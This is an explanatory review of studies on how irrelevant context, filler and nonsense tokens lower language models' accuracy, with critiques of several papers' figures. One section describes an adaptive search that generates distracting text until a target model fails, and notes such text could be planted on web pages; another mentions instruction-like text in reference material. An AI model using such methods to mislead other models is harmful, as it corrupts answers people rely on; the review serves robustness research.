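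Irrelevant text made some of these failures worse. In a second version of the experiment, Gamage added descriptions of 20 tools that the task didn't need, which raised the average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. The share of reports without bullet points at that turn fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Mistral also met a requirement less often, beginning its report with the word "STATUS" 73% of the time instead of 100%.

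Gamage thinks the rules lose influence as more text competes for the model's attention, but acknowledges that the model may instead be copying its earlier responses. A report that includes the incident number would then be an example for the next report to follow, and so would a report with a stray bullet point. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the models always saw their own earlier responses.

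These results limit what a test of one instruction can show about forgotten steps. A model that breaks a ban on bullet points has added something, not omitted a step. A model that repeats an incident number for 25 turns may only be copying it from the previous turn. In the bakery question, by contrast, the model has to subtract the two years of closure once, late in the calculation, with no earlier example to copy. In that respect, the subtraction is closest to the required ending, which models often left out. But neither study tested steps in reasoning, so the rates for formatting rules don't show how often models skip a subtraction.

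## How fast do errors rise as distractors are added?

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and tried many versions of it. Of the problems a model solved without the sentence, it got every version right for at most 18%. Later experiments varied the number, kind and length of the distractors to find out how errors grow.

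### Problems with a set number of distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, wrote a program that controls both the number of steps in a problem and the number of distractors. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, consists of problems that the program generates in four stages:

1. It draws a *dependency graph*, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another.
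2. It chooses a path through the graph. The last quantity on the path becomes the question, and the length of the path sets the number of steps.
3. It adds m quantities that are not on the path. Some depend on quantities in the solution, but nothing in the solution depends on them, so the answer stays the same.
4. It turns every relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

In one example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets at Arts Campus. All calculations are modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, and 4 × 4 = 16, so the answer is 1. One extra sentence gives the number of supermarkets on another campus, and another defines the number of seafood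 shops as a sum of three other quantities. These are hard distractors because they aren't needed for the answer but look just like the sentences that are.

A second program reads the model's written solution and gives it three scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- **Step accuracy** requires every calculation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- **Path accuracy** requires the solution to include every necessary quantity and no irrelevant ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
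- **Answer accuracy** requires only the right final answer.

GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose all the right quantities in one problem but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. It passed on path accuracy but failed on the other two measures.

Answer accuracy stayed relatively high as the number of distractors rose. Yang and colleagues think this is because the models had learned the required solution format from examples in the prompt. Another likely reason is that there are only five possible answers, so a model that makes a mistake can still give the right number about one time in five.

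### The error curve and its exponent

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. All six made more errors as the number of distractors grew. On 5-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with 1 distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

They report that the error rate E roughly follows a power law in the number of distractors m:

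E(m) = E(1) × m^δ

The exponent δ shows how quickly errors grow relative to their starting level, since doubling the number of distractors multiplies the error rate by 2^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, Yang and colleagues give a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the distractors would then raise the error rate by about 8% in the first case and 40% in the second. If a model had a 10% error rate with one distractor, the formula would predict these rates with fifteen:

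- δ = 0.11: 10% × 15^0.11 ≈ 13%
- δ = 0.49: 10% × 15^0.49 ≈ 38%

Longer problems have more steps that can fail, but this alone would not raise the exponent. If errors are rare and distractors multiply the chance of an error by the same factor at every step, a five-step problem will fail about two and a half times as often as a two-step one, however many distractors there are, so both will have the same exponent. A higher exponent for longer problems therefore implies that distractors raise the chance of an error at each step by a larger factor when the problem is longer.

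However, the reported exponent does not fit the reported scores. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, which implies a δ of about 0.13. A δ of 0.49 would have raised the error rate from 57% to 215%, which is impossible. Yang and colleagues may have fitted the curve to a different score or to part of the range. The scores are good evidence that more distractors cause more errors, but the exponents are too doubtful to use for predictions.

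Even a power law that fits well would stop holding with enough distractors, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. With a δ of 0.13, Grok-3-Beta's fitted curve would reach 100% at about 75 distractors.

### Why similar distractors add up

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of attention to derive a different curve. An attention head scores every item in the context. In the model, the decisive item's score has an upper limit, while the distractors' scores vary at random. The head fails if even one distractor scores too high, so failure depends on the highest distractor score, which tends to rise as the number of distractors, N, grows.

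Let q be the chance that a single distractor scores low enough to be harmless, and let a₀ be the model's accuracy when it cannot use the decisive item, for example by guessing. Then:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × q^N

If q is 0.98 and guessing never works, accuracy can be at most 82% with 10 distractors, 36% with 50 and 13% with 100. To prevent this decline, the decisive item's lead has to grow roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N) for N distractors, which rises only from 3.0 at 100 distractors to 4.3 at 10,000.

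N includes only distractors similar enough to compete with the decisive item, so a long passage of unrelated prose may add very few. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this by keeping the context length fixed and changing the distractors. Of the kinds they tried, distractors in the same format as the target fact lowered accuracy the most.

The theorem describes a single head whose distractor scores are independent, but a real model has many heads, and sentences built from one template probably get similar scores. Grok-3-Beta's scores of 43% and 19% can't show which curve is better, because losing about 6% of the remaining accuracy with each extra distractor fits them exactly as well as a power law does.

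Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested a much wider range. Their prompts assign a value to each of 46 categories, such as "impressionism" for visual art, and then repeatedly replace it. The model must then give either the first or the latest value for each category. The other values in that category act as hard distractors.

Across 39 models, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of values, with accuracy falling about 14 percentage points per doubling. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values per category, then fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Both questions followed the same text, so text length can't explain the difference in accuracy.

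Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 out of a maximum of about 188 on a summary measure of recalling the latest value, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22. Yet o1 recalled the first value perfectly even with 300 values per category.

### Which kinds of noise do most harm?

NoisyBench, built by Lee and colleagues, compares different kinds of distractor rather than different numbers of them. Its 11 test sets cover questions about documents, reasoning, tool use and alignment, which here includes social bias and a model's attitude to its own survival. The table shows how far each model's average score fell from its score on the clean version. The last column gives the fall under hard distractors, recalculated using the ordinary mean of the same 11 scores.

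| Model | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors | Hard distractors, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
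| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

Hard distractors did the most harm to every model by either measure. Random chat was worse than random documents for four of the seven.

Lee and colleagues emphasise the 80.6% fall in the last row, but it depends heavily on how they averaged the scores. They used the *harmonic mean*, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

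harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard distractors, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.8% on a test of customer service for a shop, which accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, while its ordinary mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8. Without the shop test, the harmonic mean falls by 51% instead of 81%, so the 81% figure overstates the model's overall loss of ability, though that loss is still large.

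The paper also contains a mistake about BBQ, the test of social bias. In the text, Lee and colleagues attribute Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% to random distractors, but their table lists the 60.5% under hard distractors. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0%, and random chat to 84.0%.

The effect of distractors also depends on the task. Hard distractors cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores on two sets of questions about several documents from 84.0% to 33.0% and from 87.3% to 37.4%, but its score on olympiad-level mathematics fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. Passages written to resemble a question probably do the most harm when the model's main job is to choose between passages. On the test about a model's own survival, random chat lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%, while hard distractors lowered it only to 82.5%.

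Chat history also had the largest effect in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They measured *instability*, which is how much accuracy on each question changed on average, whether up or down. For GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers from the same test caused more instability than random web pages, random tokens or meaningless words. The researchers suggest that text in the same format as the task disrupts the model more.

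A model might also treat requests from an old conversation as current. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference material containing text that resembles instructions, and found that such text can distract larger models more easily than smaller ones. This problem differs from that of a misleading fact, because a model that is better at following instructions may be worse at ignoring the wrong ones.

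### Does length alone cause errors?

Every added distractor also lengthens the prompt. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of content by using filler with little or no meaning. Each prompt gave the information needed for the task, then the filler, then the question. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming.

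With essays as filler and about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without a mistake, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. The model recited and answered in separate runs, so the test shows that it could find the problems, but not that it did so while answering.

Replacing the essays with spaces reduced the damage but didn't remove it. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral lost at least 7% on every task, and Llama lost 48% on the sums. In one problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it couldn't calculate x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

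In the strictest test, Du and colleagues *masked* the filler so that the attention heads couldn't attend to it at all. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Change with 7,500 masked tokens | Change with 30,000 | Mistral, no filler | Change with 7,500 masked tokens | Change with 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0% | −35.0 | −50.0 | 66.0% | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −3.3 | −19.6 | 64.5% | −4.8 | −15.1 |
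| Multiple choice | 62.8% | −15.9 | −21.1 | 53.8% | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −22.0 | −50.0 | 34.8% | −8.5 | −7.9 |

Masked text can't distract a model, but it still increases the distance between the information and the question. In Llama and Mistral, attention depends on how far apart two tokens are, so the drop in performance in this test must come from that distance. The models may have had too little training on such long distances.

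Distance explains only part of the drop. Du and colleagues also placed the spaces at the start of the prompt, so that the question came directly after the information. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The models could attend to the spaces, and even a tiny weight on each of 30,000 spaces leaves less attention for the useful text. The effect of "length alone" therefore seems to combine greater distance with more thinly spread attention.

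Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost at most 4 elsewhere. Claude appears to have lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its results are hard to trust because the paper gives the same four figures for the summation and programming tasks. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

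Length probably explains little of the decline in GSM-DC. Fifteen extra sentences add only a few hundred tokens, and adding 3,750 masked tokens lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores on school mathematics by only about 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues put 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before questions and found that even 10 made individual answers measurably unstable. Among the tenth of questions that lost the most accuracy, the loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for GPT-5.5.

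More text also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. So a model may answer a question correctly after a short distraction but incorrectly after a long one, or the reverse.

### Searching for the worst distractor

A researcher can also search for text that makes a particular model fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, did this with multiple-choice questions and report an average fall of over 45% on four benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method:

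1. A language model writes several additions to a question, each designed to make one of the wrong options more tempting.
2. An automatic check rejects additions that change the question's meaning or make it too long.
3. The target model answers each new version several times.
4. The search continues from the versions with the fewest correct answers, adding more text, until it finds some that the target model gets wrong every time.

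Huang and colleagues compared this search with simpler changes on a sample of questions. Seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions. Their average fell to 77.4% when a language model added distracting text in a single attempt, and to 75.7% when it made the wording longer but kept the meaning. With the distractors from the search, their average fell to 32.3%.

The first three figures come from testing one version of each question, while the last comes from choosing the most harmful of many versions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 95% of all possible distractors. If a search tries 50 independent random distractors, the chance that at least one makes the model fail is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On a set of such questions, the model would score about 95% with one random distractor per question, but about 8% under the search. A real search can be even more effective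 because it builds on additions that have already done harm.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to select questions that were easy to disturb, which raised the search's success rate from 59% to 82%.

The search finds real weaknesses, since distractors it found using one model also lowered the scores of others. Its results matter most when someone can choose text to mislead a model, for example by planting it on a web page. The fall of about 7 points without a search is a better guide to the effect of ordinary clutter. The result from Shi and colleagues lies between the two, because they didn't search for harmful distractors but counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with each distractor they tried.

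### Which of the three errors do the tests detect?

Most of these tests can show that distractors cause errors but can't identify the kind of error. What they can detect depends on what they record:

| Test | What it records | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Every written step | Omitted steps, but path accuracy also falls when a model uses an irrelevant quantity |
| First or latest value (Chattaraj and Raj) | The value the model gives | A wrong choice from the context, or an invented value |
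| NoisyBench | A score for each task | A mixture of all three errors |
| Length tests (Du and colleagues) | Final answers and separate recitations | Failure to use information that the model can find |
| Adaptive distraction | The chosen option, with and without distractors | Errors on questions the model could answer before |

None of these tests isolates wrong retrieval from parametric memory. In GSM-DC and the test of first and latest values, all the necessary facts are in the prompt, so a model that uses the wrong one has made a similar mistake, but with its context instead of its memory. Adaptive distraction comes closer, because a model that answers correctly without the distractor probably knows the fact, which makes fabricated recall unlikely. But when the distractor is added, the model may choose a wrong option because it recalls a different fact, skips a check or accepts a suggestion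 in the added text.

Chattaraj and Raj found that models rarely invented an answer when asked for the latest value. Of the models' errors, 56% were other values from the same category, 43% were failures to give any value, and only 0.2% were values that had not appeared in the prompt. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which errors first came from values close to the right one, then from much earlier ones, and finally included hallucinated values when the competition was strongest. The studies may disagree because they used different models or defined invented values differently. These results are weak evidence about fabricated recall of facts about the world, because the prompt gives the model a list of plausible answers.

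Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the errors that GPT-5.4 made only after they added meaningless words. They did this for questions on which its accuracy had changed by more than 20%. The table gives the share of each kind of new error in four sets of questions:

| New error | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GPQA (graduate science) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
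|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 61.6% | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Wrong rule or concept | 24.7% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Wrong fact | 7.4% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 96.0% |
| Solved the wrong problem | 6.3% | 4.8% | 19.4% | 0.8% |

With the same kind of irrelevant text, the errors were mostly wrong calculations on one question set and almost all wrong facts on another. The kind of error therefore depends heavily on what the question requires, and recall errors will be rare on a benchmark of arithmetic problems, whatever distractors it uses.

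These labels still don't match the three errors exactly. "Wrong calculation" includes miscounts and bookkeeping mistakes, some of which may be omitted steps. "Wrong fact" covers both wrong retrieval and fabricated recall. To separate the last two errors, researchers would have to find out which facts a model has stored, as WikiProfile does, and then ask about those facts with increasing numbers of distractors.

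## Are newer models still affected?

Much of the evidence on distractors comes from models that developers have since replaced. Irrelevant text can still greatly change newer models' answers to particular questions. Their average scores often barely change, so the averages can make the problem seem largely gone.

### One irrelevant clause

A well-known demonstration of the problem comes from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. For a test called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. ("NoOp" is short for "no operation".)

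In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Adding the clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Some models did no better when given eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

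The kiwi mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of the three errors. The model adds an unnecessary subtraction, but it also omits a step, since checking whether small kiwis still count would have prevented the mistake.

### Are the clauses really irrelevant?

Another GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Loaves cost $9 each and muffins $3 each, so the expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which counted as an error. But the question makes the donation a condition, so a reader could reasonably think it affects the answer. The kiwi problem is clearer because the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

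*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether ambiguity of this kind explains the drop in accuracy. Apple had not released its clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new one for each of 1,000 problems, which gave them 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. These two clauses show the difference:

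- **Kept as irrelevant:** "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", in a problem about a later total.
- **Removed as ambiguous:** "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", because a model might use the older price.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they included all the clauses, they found almost the same drop in accuracy as Apple had. When they kept only the clauses that GPT-5.5 had labelled truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

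The post presents this as evidence that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o, which Apple tested, also lost almost no accuracy once the ambiguous clauses were removed. If the audit is sound, it shows that the original test exaggerated the problem, not that newer models have overcome it.

According to the post, people rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a model that uses the detail is making a sensible guess. *DIMSUM* (2025) makes a related point about the older test by Shi and colleagues. Mentioning a brother's shoe size in a problem about a bank balance makes the text incoherent, or at least awkward, so it is hard to write a clause that fits the story but clearly doesn't affect the answer. This defence works for a short question from one person, but less well for search results or old conversations, where much of the text is irrelevant to the question.

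### How much can 117 questions show?

Only 117 of the 945 questions passed GPT-5.5's audit. If a model gets 95% of 117 questions right, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, because some questions are versions of the same problem with different numbers. The result rules out a 30-point fall in accuracy but not a fall of 4 or 5 points, which would roughly double a 5% error rate.

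Claude Opus, which also audited the clauses, kept 36% of them, or about 340. The drop was again too small to distinguish from zero, and the larger sample makes this result more convincing. But the two auditors agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.32). The examples above suggest why, since Luis's days off and last month's price are both details about the past, and it isn't obvious why only the price should be ambiguous.

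A more serious problem is that the audit used language models to select which clauses to keep. If the clauses that mislead other models also mislead GPT-5.5, it may label them ambiguous. The audit would then remove the hardest fair distractors along with the unfair ones. Human labels would help distinguish the two.

People did choose the clauses in a study by Qu and Gomes (2026), *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that left the answer unchanged but could plausibly distract a solver. They also wrote neutral clauses for comparison, and used a set of problems in which the extra clause requires one more calculation. The table shows how each addition changed accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning:

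| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, without a number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral, with a number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Requires one more calculation | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Plausible but irrelevant | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

All three models lost far more accuracy to a clause they should have ignored than to one they needed to use. However, Qu and Gomes chose the clauses by hand to mislead the model, so some may still be ambiguous. The neutral clauses with a number are better evidence, because a reader has little reason to use a number that appears only in a descriptive remark. The models still lost 2 to 8 points on these, though the audited sample of 117 questions could easily miss an effect of that size. All three models date from 2024, so these results don't show how newer ones would do.

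Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama the irrelevant clause causes the error. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but not with the irrelevant one, and copied its internal numbers from the neutral version into the other. Copying them at layers up to 22 of 80 restored the correct answer's probability almost completely, but by layer 36 it hardly helped. Other tests suggest that the model chooses its operations between these layers, so the clause seems to affect that choice rather than the arithmetic. This fits both explanations, since a model that reasonably took the clause to be relevant would also choose different operations.

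Another of Apple's claims has weakened. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with stricter statistics and found a significant change in performance in only eight. The changed problems also contained larger numbers on average, which accounted for four of the eight cases. The retest did not cover the effect of adding irrelevant clauses.

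### Opposite changes that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues looked for changes in individual answers that don't show up in an average. They put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", before questions from four benchmarks, so the added text had no meaning to misinterpret. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each of ten such passages.

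Let s_i0 be a model's chance of answering question i correctly on its own, and s_ij its chance after nonsense passage j. With M passages, the change for that question is:

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

Zhang and colleagues summarise the changes over all N questions in three ways:

- **Average change** lets gains and losses cancel: Δ = (1/N) Σ_i Δ_i
- **Instability** ignores the direction of each change: I = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|
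- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the most harmed tenth of the questions: W = −(1/m) Σ Δ_i, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δ_i, where m is a tenth of N, rounded up.

With the nonsense words added, one of GPT-5.4's answers became correct and another became wrong. The first question was which vowel in a list has no vertical axis of symmetry. Given the question alone, the model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but after the nonsense words it correctly chose E. The other question was which team came second in Group C of football's 2018–19 Champions League. The model correctly answered Liverpool when given the question alone, but Napoli after the nonsense words. The Napoli answer looks like wrong retrieval, because Napoli played in the same group and the model could produce the right team.

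These are single answers, but suppose the model's accuracy on the two questions was as follows:

| Question | Alone | After nonsense words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel without a vertical axis | 40% | 90% | +50 |
| Second place in Group C | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The average change is zero, while the instability is 50 points. A benchmark that reports only the average would show no effect.

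The real results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
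| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models tested without reasoning. Its average never moved by more than 0.9 points, but on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, its worst-affected tenth lost 12 points, compared with 53 for Mistral Large 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's GPQA average rose by 8.5 points, but its worst-affected tenth lost 21.5.

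Averages weren't always stable either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. A small change can also reflect low initial accuracy rather than robustness. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed on Humanity's Last Exam, but it had answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with.

These results are compatible with those of the LessWrong post, which measured only averages. The post's problems were also easy. When a model answers about 95% of questions correctly, few answers can improve, so gains can't offset many losses. A fall of 0 to 2 points therefore suggests that the truly irrelevant clauses changed few answers in either direction. Zhang and colleagues mostly used harder questions, which leave more room for both gains and losses.

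### How much of the change is chance?

Models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change even if nobody added any text. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its scores in two batches of 20 answers will differ by at least 20 points about 27% of the time. Instability includes every such difference. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because that measure selects the questions with the largest losses, including those where the loss was due only to chance.

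To estimate the effect of luck, Zhang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which the nonsense words do nothing. They drew both the "alone" and the "with nonsense" answers at random from answers the model gave without added text. They calculated the same measures, repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average results from the real ones. The figures in the table above include this correction.

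On GPQA, GPT-5.5 appeared to lose 28.9 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but the simulations produced a loss of 16.8 points by chance alone, which leaves about 12. Subtracting the average effect of chance is only an approximation, because chance and a real effect can interact when researchers select the worst questions.

A second method avoids that selection problem. Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to find the worst-affected tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss on those questions. If the nonsense words had no effect, the measured loss would average zero. GPT-5.5 lost 15.6 points on GPQA, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4, and Mistral Large 3 lost 61.7. The interval was above zero for all eight models on all four benchmarks, so the effect is real, although its size for GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

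### Which questions change, and how?

Different models change their answers on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Noise can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly consistent. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models' errors on known facts.

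A developer therefore can't use one model to compile a list of fragile questions for testing another. Three language models rated each question's ambiguity, and their ratings had almost no correlation with how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that GPT-5.4 answered inconsistently on its own, with a correlation of 0.21, but that inconsistency didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

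The nonsense words also corrected some kinds of error more often than they caused them. The new errors that Zhang and colleagues labelled for GPT-5.4 were mostly wrong calculations on MMLU-Pro and wrong facts on SimpleQA. They labelled the errors that disappeared in the same way:

| Error that disappeared | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 36.8% | 23.3% | 12.9% | 0% |
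| Wrong rule or concept | 21.1% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Wrong fact | 21.1% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 97.9% |
| Solved the wrong problem | 21.1% | 18.9% | 31.4% | 2.1% |

On MMLU-Pro, wrong calculations made up 62% of the new errors and 37% of the errors that disappeared. Solving the wrong problem, as in the vowel question, made up 6% of the new errors and 21% of those that disappeared. The nonsense words may therefore do more than add random noise, although some of the labelled questions will have switched between right and wrong only by chance.

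On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors that appeared or disappeared were wrong facts, so the ones that disappeared were probably failures of recall rather than missing knowledge.

### Later training can increase instability

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and nonsense passages of 1,000 tokens. After instruction tuning, Qwen3.5-9B's instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 13.7 to 21.3. Gemma 4 12B's instability rose from 6.7 to 8.4 and its worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7.

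Higher accuracy leaves more room for a drop, which may explain part of the result for Gemma, whose accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%. It can't explain much of the result for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Another possible explanation is that the further training made the models more certain of their choices. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, so if a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, switching to another causes a very large change.

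Tests on the open model Olmo 3 suggest that several stages of training contribute to instability. It first appeared during pretraining, as the model became more accurate. It rose when developers trained the model on example responses, though accuracy changed only modestly, and again when they trained it to prefer better responses.

These findings partly conflict with those of Liu and Chu, who found that instruction tuning made models much less vulnerable to distracting sentences. Liu and Chu measured average accuracy, and in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma's average loss also shrank after further training, from 0.5 points to 0.1, though it lost much more than before on its worst-affected questions. Qwen's average loss grew from 1.0 points to 4.5.

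### Most of the tests limited reasoning

Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off in their main experiment, or set it to the lowest level for models that didn't allow turning it off. This makes the nonsense words easier to study, but many people use these models with reasoning on. Reasoning reduces the instability without removing it.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model reasons. The models that Rodionov and colleagues tested were reasoning normally and still lost accuracy after long passages of Shakespeare. Reasoning can also make some disruptions worse. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions, and GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than off. Its average loss of 14.7 points from keyboard errors was the largest among the leading commercial models tested. Unlike nonsense words placed before a question, though,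 typing errors change the question itself.

### Models released since mid-2026

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from tests like these for GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether the most capable public models are more stable than GPT-5.5.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a technical report from November 2026, describes a test in which one newer model answered factual questions with and without retrieved documents that didn't contain the answer. Its scores were 30–40% lower with the documents. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%. This is a base model, so a finished chatbot would probably lose less.

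Other recent studies tested slightly older models, with mixed results. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems that required four steps. Most of the models were stable with up to 32 extra rules, and Qwen3.5-9B still scored perfectly with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. In *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), which tests whether models remember how a user sounded in earlier conversations, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 59% to 53% as the number of irrelevant conversations rose from three to ten. GPT-5.5 scored about 44% with three and 45% with ten. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

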